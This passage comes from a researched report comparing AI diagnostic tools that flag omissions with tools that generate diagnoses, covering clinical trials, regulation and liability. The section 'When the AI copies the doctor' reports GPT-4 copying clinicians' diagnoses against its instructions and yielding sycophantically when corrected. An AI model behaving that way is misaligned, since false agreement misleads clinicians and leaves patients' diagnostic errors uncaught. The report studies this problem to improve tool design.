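Everett and colleagues give the AI's own score as 87% in their results and 90% in their abstract. The 87% appears to be the average of 30 AI answers, while the 90% is the median of 89.5%, rounded up. Both may slightly understate what GPT-4 could do, because the researchers scored only the first three of the seven next steps it suggested, although nobody had asked it to rank them.

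Doctors in both groups came close to the AI's score, unlike those in Goh's trial. Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design, which probably helped, if only because every doctor had to paste in the whole case and so received a full answer. But these doctors were also more used to chatbots than Goh's. Only 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in Goh's trial.

The 3-point difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). The researchers designed the trial to detect a 10-point difference, so it can't show that the order makes no difference.

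### What changed in the doctors' decisions

The doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 percentage points higher (1.1 to 16) than the second-opinion group on the final diagnosis and next steps, which Everett and colleagues call the "clinically actionable" part of the answer. This part accounts for 4 of the rubric's 19 points, so the difference is about a third of a rubric point per case. The groups were within half a percentage point of each other on the rest of the rubric, which covers the list of possible diagnoses and the evidence for and against each.

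The lead on actionable decisions is the best evidence for showing the AI's answer first, but it is tentative. The statistical test treated every case as independent, even though each doctor completed about four. A few unusually good or bad doctors could therefore have a large effect on the result, and the interval is too narrow. The result was also one of several secondary comparisons, and making more comparisons increases the likelihood that one will look significant by chance. Everett and colleagues describe the whole study as exploratory.

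For the second-opinion group, the researchers could see exactly what the AI changed. After reviewing its answer, doctors' actionable scores:

- rose in 52 cases (36%);
- fell in 12 cases (8%);
- stayed the same in 83 cases.

These counts add up to 147, but the group completed 146 cases, so one of the counts must be slightly off. The improvements were also larger than the losses. In eight cases a doctor went from no points to full marks, whereas 11 of the 12 losses were a single point. This fits the overall scores, in which the AI mainly reduced the number of very poor answers.

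The 8% is still a concern because these doctors gave up a better answer after seeing the AI's, although some might have changed their answers just from rethinking the case.

Nobody can produce the same count for the first-opinion group, because those doctors never recorded what they would have decided alone. The AI may have led them to abandon right answers more than 8% of the time, or less. A clinic can check how often its clinicians switch from a right diagnosis to a wrong one because of the AI only if they write down their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

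Committing to a diagnosis first takes longer. Doctors in the second-opinion group averaged 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 in the first-opinion group, a difference that could be chance. But six doctors in the second-opinion group didn't follow the instructions. Some, for instance, pasted in the case without their answers. When these six were excluded, the gap grew to 92 seconds and was statistically significant. An extra minute and a half per patient is a lot of time in a busy clinic, although clinicians there have to write a diagnosis in the record anyway.

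### When the AI copies the doctor

Researchers usually worry that clinicians will anchor on the AI's answers. Everett and colleagues suspected this in their first-opinion group, partly because an earlier radiology study had found it, but they did not measure it. They did find that the AI anchored on the doctor's answers.

GPT-4's instructions were to finish its own analysis before considering the doctor's answers. But it received those answers together with the case, and everything an LLM has received can affect what it writes next. The researcher who ran the sessions noticed that the AI's "independent" analysis often resembled the doctor's, so the team checked whether the doctor's answers had influenced it.

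In 14 of 29 second-opinion cases (48%), the AI's list included all three of the doctor's original diagnoses. The comparison group was 29 first-opinion cases with the same vignettes, in which the AI had not seen a doctor's answer. Its lists in those cases included all three of the same doctors' diagnoses only once (3%). The AI also listed all of the doctor's next steps in 52% of the second-opinion cases, compared with 24% of the first-opinion cases.

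The exact percentages may not hold elsewhere, because the sample covered only two of the six vignettes and the team used another model, GPT-4o, to match phrases with the same meaning. But the difference between 14 cases and one is too large to dismiss as chance.

Some of the doctor's diagnoses that an AI repeats are right, but repeating them leaves less room for ones the doctor missed. GPT-4 listed only five diagnoses, so after repeating the doctor's three, it could add only two. Copying also makes agreement misleading, because a doctor who sees the AI list the same diagnosis will naturally feel more confident in it, even if the AI got it from the doctor.

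An invented example shows how much this could matter. A doctor diagnoses 70 of 100 cases correctly. An independent AI is right 80% of the time, whether or not the doctor is right. When both are wrong, they choose the same wrong diagnosis a quarter of the time. The second column below assumes that the AI copies the doctor's diagnosis in half of the cases.

| | Independent AI | AI that copies half the time |
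|---|---|---|
| Doctor's errors for which the AI gives the right answer | 24 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Cases in which the doctor and the AI agree | 58 | 79 |
| Share of those agreements that are right | 97% | 80% |

The AI that copies the clinician's diagnosis catches half as many errors, but it probably seems more reliable because it agrees with the clinician more often. Copying is especially bad in a flagging tool, which is meant to identify what the clinician left out. A generating tool can't copy the clinician's diagnosis if it answers before the clinician has written one.

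Everett and colleagues connect the copying to sycophancy, the tendency of LLMs to agree with their users. Earlier research has linked sycophancy to training that rewards answers people rate highly. In one exchange in the trial, GPT-4 said that a patient with a temperature of 99.6 °F had a fever. When a doctor pointed out that the case didn't mention a fever, GPT-4 immediately agreed and thanked the doctor. The doctor was right here, but an AI that agrees so readily is less useful when the doctor is wrong.

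The problem may affect tools already in use, such as AI Consult, which also reads the clinician's diagnosis before commenting on it. The first version of AI Consult sometimes endorsed mistakes already in the notes. Anchoring would explain this, but the model might have made the same mistakes on its own.

A developer could run the AI twice to prevent it from directly copying the clinician's list of diagnoses. On the first run, the AI would see only the patient's history and test results and make its own list. On the second, it would compare the two lists. This is safer than giving a model the clinician's list and instructing it to ignore it.

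### Isabel as a reminder

Isabel already worked somewhat like this in 2006. It did not use the doctor's own diagnosis, so it could not repeat a diagnosis just because the doctor had written it.

Ramnarayan and colleagues measured what the list added after doctors and students had decided on a workup. The 52 participants who completed all 12 of their written cases left out at least one important diagnosis in an average of 5.5 cases before seeing the list and 5.0 afterwards. They made these omissions slightly more often in easy cases than in difficult ones, which is a good reason to check routine patients too.

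In 94 of the 751 attempts at a case, or one in eight, participants added an important diagnosis after seeing Isabel's list. The number of cases with an omission fell by less than that because a workup had to include every important diagnosis to count as having no omission. Each added diagnosis was on the list, so the list, and not just a second look at the case, probably prompted the additions.

The list also led participants to add irrelevant diagnoses. The average workup grew from 3.9 diagnoses to 5.7, and the number that the expert panel considered irrelevant doubled from 0.7 to 1.4. Students added more irrelevant diagnoses per case (1.1) than consultants did (0.3). After seeing the list, participants added 86 important tests but also deleted 64 important tests that they had already planned.

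A second study, *Diagnostic omission errors in acute paediatric practice* (Ramnarayan, Winrow and colleagues, 2006), applied the same approach to real patients. Junior doctors at four English children's units could consult Isabel whenever they felt unsure about a diagnosis. They had to record their own diagnoses and plans before the website displayed ten suggestions. A panel of four consultants then used the medical records to decide which diagnoses a safe workup needed to include.

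Of the 104 workups with available records, 47 (45.2%) were unsafe before the doctor saw Isabel's list and 34 (32.7%) were unsafe afterwards. Most of the improvement was among the most junior doctors, whose unsafe workups fell from 28 to 17, while those of the more senior trainees fell from 19 to 17.

In another five cases, Isabel suggested an important diagnosis that the doctor had missed, and the doctor ignored it. Doctors therefore made good use of the list in 13 of the 18 cases where it could have helped, or 72%. That is a fairly high value of *a* in the earlier formula for flags, probably because these doctors were unsure and had asked for help, whereas Penda's clinicians received red alerts whether they wanted them or not.

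However, doctors completed both steps for only 125 of the 6,903 children with medical complaints whom the units assessed during the five months, fewer than 2%. They tried to open Isabel 595 times and logged in successfully 226 times. Slow connections and a shortage of computers were partly to blame, but many doctors also complained that having to record all their decisions first was cumbersome. Any second-opinion workflow that requires extra typing shares this practical weakness.

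The study had no control group, and its evidence that workups improved is clearer than its evidence that diagnoses did. The doctor's revised list added the child's final diagnosis in only three of the 104 cases. Two of the authors later held shares in the company that sells Isabel. Still, the study is one of the few to test generated diagnoses with real patients, and it suggests that a list can reduce omissions even after a doctor has committed to a workup.

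### Suggestions before the first question

The Isabel studies can't show whether the same list would have worked better if doctors had seen it earlier. Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues (2014), in *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, argue that it would. Doctors think of a few possible diagnoses within seconds of meeting a patient, and those first ideas determine which questions they ask. A doctor who suspects gastritis may never ask whether the pain comes on with exertion, so a program that relies on the doctor's notes will lack that information too. By the time the program responds, the doctor has also settled on an explanation and may be reluctant to change it.

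To test this, the researchers had 297 English general practitioners (GPs) diagnose nine simulated patients with chest pain, abdominal pain or breathlessness. In every case, a condition more common than the correct diagnosis could explain some of the symptoms. For example, one patient had ovarian cancer that could be mistaken for irritable bowel syndrome, and another had appendicitis that resembled a urinary infection.

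Unlike the doctors in Everett's trial, the GPs had to gather information themselves. Each one read a short introduction and then requested details of the history, examination and tests, while a researcher on the phone selected the answers. The researchers randomly assigned the GPs to one of three groups:

- The control group had no suggestions.
- The early group saw a list of possible diagnoses before asking anything. The list was in random order, had an average of 17 entries, and stayed on the screen for at least 20 seconds.
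- The late group gave a diagnosis and a plan first, and then saw the diagnoses that their questions had not yet ruled out. They could ask more questions and change their answers.

In the timing experiments, the late list came closest to a strict flagging tool because it depended on what the GP had already done. It was, in effect, a list of diagnoses the GP had not yet ruled out. For example, if a GP had checked a patient with chest pain for tenderness and found none, the list left out costochondritis, an inflammation of the cartilage that joins the ribs to the breastbone.

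GPs made the correct diagnosis in 63% of cases without suggestions, 65% with late ones and 69% with early ones. The early group's odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.31 times the control group's (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.66). The late group's odds were 1.10 times the control group's (0.88 to 1.37), a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers estimate that early suggestions would lead to one more correct diagnosis for every 17 patients like these, with a plausible range of 9 to 146.

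Kostopoulou and colleagues do not report a direct comparison of the groups given early and late suggestions. A rough calculation from their published figures puts the early group's odds at about 1.2 times the late group's, with an interval from just under 1 to about 1.5. Early suggestions may well be better, but chance could also explain the difference, so these results don't establish that only early suggestions work.

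The experiment also tested suggestions under ideal circumstances, since every full list contained the correct diagnosis. A program in a clinic will sometimes omit it, and an early list without the correct diagnosis might lead the doctor to ask about the wrong conditions.

Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues (2017), in *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system*, later built early suggestions into an electronic record. Thirty-four GPs used their usual record in consultations with six actors playing patients, and used the new tool with six others on a different day. The GPs' diagnoses were more accurate with the tool, with no measurable change in the tests they ordered or the length of the consultation. This shows that early suggestions can improve accuracy in a realistic consultation. The study had no group that received late suggestions, so it did not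 test whether timing matters.

In *Should electronic differential diagnosis support be used early or late* (2021), Sibbald, Monteiro and colleagues randomly assigned 67 medical students, 62 residents and 61 practicing doctors from six Canadian medical schools to use Isabel, an electronic diagnosis-support tool, early or late in the diagnostic process. According to a 2021 summary by Patient Safety Learning, a British patient-safety organization, Isabel increased the number of diagnoses participants considered and their chance of a correct one, whether they used it early or late.

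In the trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Enhancing Clinicians’ diagnostic Hypotheses with Electronic Differential Diagnosis support*, the researchers predicted that early use would help most, but the trial did not show this. The result is a little more convincing because they had no obvious reason to favor it. It also counts against the idea that late suggestions fail because doctors have already made up their minds.

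### A tool that only critiques

The tools in these experiments all showed clinicians a list of possible diagnoses. Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995), in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, tested a tool that instead critiqued the user's work. AIDA helped medical technologists identify antibodies in a patient's blood so that blood banks could avoid giving the patient blood their immune system would attack. Across four cases, technologists with AIDA misdiagnosed less often than a group with no decision support. If AIDA had no effect, a difference that large would occur by chance fewer than five times in a million.

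That is good evidence that critiques can prevent wrong answers, which the early work on ATTENDING and ONCOCIN did not show. But Guerlain's control group had no help, so the result doesn't show that a critique works better than an answer. The task also suits this kind of software unusually well. Technologists identify antibodies largely by ruling them out one at a time, and a program can check each step, whereas doctors have no comparable rule for when they have asked enough questions about stomach pain.

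Critiquing might have its biggest advantage in cases that the software's knowledge doesn't fully cover. In a review of critiquing systems, DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defense research center, notes that they can operate with limited knowledge. If a generating tool has no information about a disease, it will still return an answer for a patient who has it, and that answer will be wrong. A critiquing tool with the same gap may flag nothing, so a technologist who works as carefully as usual can still reach the right answer.

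But this depends on the technologist not treating the lack of an objection as approval. The mammogram readers in Alberdi's experiment seem to have done that with unmarked films. A program with incomplete knowledge can also object to a correct step. An overall error rate for four cases combines those a program handles well with those it doesn't, so a fair test of critiques has to report the two groups separately and compare each with unaided work.

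### Should the clinician or the AI go first?

The argument for having clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's is that it protects their independent judgement. If a clinician has already written "heart attack" and the AI then generates "gastritis", the disagreement is a reason to look again. A clinician who reads "gastritis" first might never think of a heart attack. Committing first also leaves a record of what the clinician thought, as Everett's trial shows.

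Early suggestions, on the other hand, are supposed to help clinicians gather better information. If a clinician sees "heart attack" on a list before taking the history of the woman with upper abdominal pain, they can ask about exertion and order an ECG while she is still in the room. A late warning may arrive when she already has a prescription. Penda also had to account for this problem in its design.

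Early suggestions may plausibly help clinicians gather better information, but there is little evidence that they do. Kostopoulou and colleagues found no difference between their groups in how many questions GPs asked or how long they took. GPs with early suggestions might have asked better questions rather than more, but the published results don't include a measure of question quality. In Everett's trial, the written cases already contained the history, examination and test results, so the first-opinion group's lead on actionable decisions can't have come from better information gathering.

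A simpler explanation is that doctors who see the AI's answer first follow it more often, and in that trial the AI was usually right. Suppose that in 20 of 100 cases the AI is right and the doctor alone would be wrong, and that the reverse is true in 8. If doctors who commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer switch to it in 60% of the 20 cases and 30% of the 8, they gain 12 right answers and lose about 2, for a net gain of about 10.

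If seeing the AI's answer first made doctors 15 percentage points more likely to end up with it, whether that answer was right or wrong, they would gain 15 right answers and lose about 4, for a net gain of about 11. Showing the AI's answer first would then look better, even though the doctors would be no better at telling its good advice from its bad advice.

The result reverses with a less accurate AI. If the 20 and the 8 are swapped, doctors who commit first get about 1 fewer right answer than they would without the AI, while doctors who see its answer first get 3 fewer. Under these assumptions, showing the AI's answer first helps only if the AI is more accurate than the doctor. A trial with a strong model and clear written cases will therefore tend to favor the first-opinion workflow, but a clinic whose patients are harder for the AI could get the opposite result.

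How early suggestions are presented probably matters too. Kostopoulou's GPs saw about 17 diagnoses in random order, which gave them no favorite to anchor on, while Everett's doctors saw five, ranked by likelihood. An unranked list may keep more of the benefit of early suggestions with less of the risk, but doctors would soon tire of reading 17 possibilities before every visit. None of these experiments compared ranked and unranked lists.

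For now, the choice should depend on whether a clinic is more worried about its clinicians missing the right disease or about the AI misleading them. If its clinicians often fail to think of the right disease and the AI has proved accurate on similar patients, early suggestions are reasonable. If the AI's accuracy on those patients is unknown, clinicians should settle on their own diagnoses before seeing the AI's, so that they have an independent answer to compare with the AI's if it is wrong. The AI should then also produce its list without access to theirs.

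## How do regulators and courts treat the two designs?

US and EU rules don't distinguish between AI that flags possible diagnostic omissions and AI that generates diagnoses. US rules depend mainly on what data the software reads, how urgent the decision is, and whether the clinician can check the basis for the advice. The EU treats almost all diagnostic AI as high-risk. Less is known about how courts will judge clinicians who use these tools, and the best evidence comes from mock jurors, not real verdicts.

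### When software is a medical device in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which may need its clearance or approval before a company can sell them. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some decision-support software. According to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software is exempt only if it meets all four of these criteria:

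1. It does not analyze medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and monitors, such as an ECG tracing.
2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It gives a health professional recommendations without replacing or directing the professional's judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them.

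FDA issued this guidance on January 6, 2026, and reissued it with a minor correction on January 29. It replaces the 2022 version and is not legally binding. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that FDA did not ask for public comment first, which is unusual for changes of this size.

The largest change is in how FDA treats software that gives one specific answer instead of a list. In 2022, FDA considered such software a device. It still holds that a specific diagnosis fails the third criterion, but it now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is software that turns symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values into a differential diagnosis, and gives a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable.

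The law firm Cooley's summary, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), describes single-answer software as eligible for the exemption. But Gonzalez and Newberger point out that such software still fails the third criterion, and FDA has chosen not to regulate it. Developers can sell it under either reading, though FDA could reverse that decision without any change in the law.

FDA's treatment of time-critical alerts has changed mostly in wording. In 2022, two FDA officials explained that software supporting urgent decisions failed the third criterion (Fulmer and Paulsen, 2022, *Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software*). FDA has since removed that condition from the third criterion but still considers urgency under the fourth, because a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. Faruq and Deoras (2026) confirm this in *Clinical Decision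 Support Software, Final Guidance* and still class an alarm for sepsis or stroke as a device.

Image analysis remains regulated under both versions. Software that marks a suspicious area on a scan is a device, and so is software that names the lesion. But a radiologist's written report counts as medical information, so software that reads only the report can qualify for the exemption.

FDA also moved its discussion of automation bias from the third criterion to the fourth. It describes commission and omission errors and argues that urgency makes the bias worse. Cooley objects that FDA supports this with a single 2004 paper. The citation is weak, but the bias is much better documented than it suggests. Goddard and colleagues reviewed 74 papers on it. The evidence about urgency is more mixed. In the tumor-cell experiment, for instance, a countdown made errors larger but no more frequent.

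The fourth criterion is better suited to commission errors than to omission errors. A clinician can review the reasons for a wrong recommendation, but has nothing to review when a tool misses a heart attack and displays nothing. FDA recommends that software tell users about missing or unexpected data. That would help if a tool stayed silent because nobody had entered the patient's blood pressure, but not if it had all the data and misjudged them.

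### The ECG notice and the list of diagnoses

For the woman with upper abdominal pain, the flagging tool displays "possible cardiac cause, no ECG on file". The tool meets the first criterion because it checks whether an ECG exists without analyzing the tracing, and the second because it uses her age, diabetes and symptoms. The FDA also allows reminders to order tests, such as a routine blood test for a patient with diabetes.

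However, a possible heart attack is urgent, and FDA classes software as a device if it uses ECG findings and blood results from the record to identify patients who may be having one. The notice would probably fail the third and fourth criteria for the same reason, although it uses less information.

The generating tool turns her symptoms into a ranked list with heart attack at the top. It meets the first two criteria, and FDA accepts prioritized lists of diagnostic options under the third. To meet the fourth, the developer should explain in plain language how the software works, what data it relies on and how well it performed in testing. This could be difficult for a company that builds its tool on another company's LLM. The list would probably fail the fourth criterion if the developer intended it for emergencies.

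A list intended for routine visits could therefore be exempt even though it gives the same warning about the same patient as a regulated alert. FDA's other examples put tools of each design on both sides of the line:

| Software | Design | FDA's position |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder to order a routine diabetes test | Flagging | Exempt if the clinician can review its basis |
| Alarm for possible sepsis or stroke | Flagging | Device |
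| Marks on abnormalities in an image (CADe) | Flagging | Device |
| Ranked list of tests to consider, based on symptoms | Generating | Exempt if the clinician can review its basis |
| Single diagnosis from symptoms and test results, with alternatives highly improbable | Generating | Device rules not enforced if it meets the other criteria |
| Ranked list of diagnoses from an image | Generating | Device |

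### The EU's rules

Diagnostic AI in the EU has to comply with the Medical Device Regulation and the AI Act. The Medical Device Regulation assigns devices to risk classes, and almost all medical device software falls in class IIa or higher, according to Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*. An outside organization called a notified body has to assess devices in these classes. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, AI devices that require this assessment are also high-risk under the AI Act. The ECG notice and the list of diagnoses would therefore both almost certainly be high-risk in the EU, even if the list were exempt in the United States.

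The European Commission has proposed changing Rule 11, its rule for classifying software. A Commission official said the aim was to avoid placing software with limited impact on patients in too high a class, according to RAPS, a regulatory affairs organization. The change will probably be modest, according to Solicitors Journal.

The AI Act also requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, companies must enable overseers to understand a system's limitations, interpret and override its output, and stay aware of automation bias.

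Awareness alone is unlikely to be enough, since teaching Skitka's students about automation errors did not reduce how many unannounced events they missed. Article 14 also refers to relying on a system's output, which fits a wrong diagnosis or a misleading green check mark better than an alert that never appears. Neither Article 14 nor the FDA's fourth criterion directly addresses under-reliance, the main problem reviewers found with red alerts in Kenya.

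These requirements do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). According to the law firm CMS, it postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027, for standalone systems and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The later date therefore applies to most diagnostic tools.

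The Commission had wanted to exclude medical devices from much of the AI Act, but the Council and the European Parliament agreed in May 2026 to keep them fully within it, according to Gleiss Lutz. After that agreement, Taylor Wessing (2026) expected the issue to return in a revision of the medical device rules, which could make those rules the primary framework for medical AI.

### Mock jurors and the missed bleed

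A regulator decides whether a company can sell a tool, but a court may have to decide whether a clinician used it carelessly. In a malpractice case, the patient usually has to show that the clinician breached a duty of care by providing care below an acceptable standard, and that this caused harm.

In March 2026, Bernstein and colleagues published an experiment in *Nature Health* in which 282 mock jurors judged breach of duty in a hypothetical malpractice case. According to an announcement from Penn State, where one of the researchers works, the radiologist in the case had missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% of participants found a breach when the radiologist had read the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result.

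If about half of the participants judged each version, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly 11 to 33 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors may see a single read as passive deference to the AI. That explanation doesn't fit this case well, because the radiologist did not defer to the AI's correct flag. The jurors may instead have taken the second read as evidence of care.

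The second read helped the radiologist, but more than half of the jurors still found a breach. This gives clinicians a reason to follow flags even when they doubt them. A flag leaves a record that a patient's lawyer can use if the clinician wrongly dismisses it. Following a false flag often leads only to an unnecessary test, which is less likely to end in a lawsuit.

Acting on more flags would help in some clinics and do harm in others. In the earlier flag example, clinicians made errors with 200 of 1,000 patients, and the tool reduced these to 144. Suppose that fear of lawsuits leads clinicians to act on 80% of correct flags instead of 50%, but also to turn right decisions into wrong ones after 20% of false flags instead of 5%. Errors would then fall to 120. But if clinicians made only 20 errors per 1,000 patients without the tool, the same behavior would raise the total to about 30.

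Clinicians might be able to defend ignoring a flag by showing how often the software is wrong. In an interview with AJMC (2026), Bernstein said people in some of his team's other experiments were more sympathetic when they knew the AI's error rate. This would matter for a tool like the heart attack warning in the first example, which was right only about 16% of the time. A jury that heard only about the one correct warning could easily think the clinician had ignored an obvious danger.

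A hypothetical case can't show how often real patients would win. In court, jurors hear expert witnesses and opposing lawyers, receive instructions from a judge, and discuss the case before reaching a verdict. A finding of breach doesn't establish that the missed bleed caused the patient's injury, and many claims settle without a trial. The experiment also didn't test whether clinicians change their behavior because of these risks.

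The result may not apply when the AI misses an abnormality. The AJMC (2026) report on the study notes that nobody knows whether reading a scan twice would reduce liability in that case. Jurors might be more forgiving because the clinician received no warning, or they might think the clinician relied too much on the AI.

### Does responsibility make doctors more careful?

If liability made doctors check AI advice better, it could improve care as well as compensate patients. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) tested a simplified version of this idea in China. The study randomly assigned 105 physicians to four groups and analyzed the 96 who passed attention checks, 24 in each group.

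Each physician diagnosed ten written cases adapted from the Chinese medical licensing exam, then saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and reasoning. Physicians who disagreed with the AI could revise their answer. Three of the groups received statements and prompts about how physicians and AI developers shared responsibility. Physicians in the "dynamic" group saw reminders of accountability when they disagreed with the AI.

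| Responsibility | Correct final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No allocation (control) | 59.2% | 15 points |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% | 19 points |
| Shared equally | 49.6% | 38 points |
| Dynamic | 71.7% | 4 points |

Telling physicians that they were fully responsible did not measurably improve their accuracy. Dynamic reminders raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points over the control group (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7). Equal responsibility clearly made physicians worse at judging when they were right. It may also have lowered their accuracy, although that difference could be due to chance.

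Physicians in the equal and dynamic groups agreed with the AI and changed their diagnoses more often than those in the other two groups. Full responsibility did not have this effect, which is some evidence against the idea that liability leads doctors to follow AI. But these physicians faced no real lawsuit, so the experiment is a weak test of liability pressure and gives only limited support to Liu and Wu's argument that such pressure alone may not overcome automation bias.

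The equal and dynamic groups changed their answers about equally often, but their final accuracy differed by 22 points. The dynamic group may have been better at choosing which answers to change, but Liu and Wu's outcome measures don't distinguish corrections from new errors. They attribute the equal group's results to shared responsibility making people less vigilant. This is plausible but untested, because they did not measure how responsible the physicians felt.

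The dynamic group's 4-point gap between confidence and accuracy also looks surprisingly small. Each physician had only ten cases, so scores could change only in steps of 10 points, and even physicians with excellent judgement would often be off by more than 4 points. The result needs a larger replication.

If this result holds up, the timing of the reminder may matter more than how the law divides responsibility. The dynamic reminder works like a flag added to a diagnosis-generating tool and prompts a second look only when the clinician and the AI disagree. A hospital could try that without a change in the law, though Liu and Wu warn that alert fatigue could weaken the effect over time.
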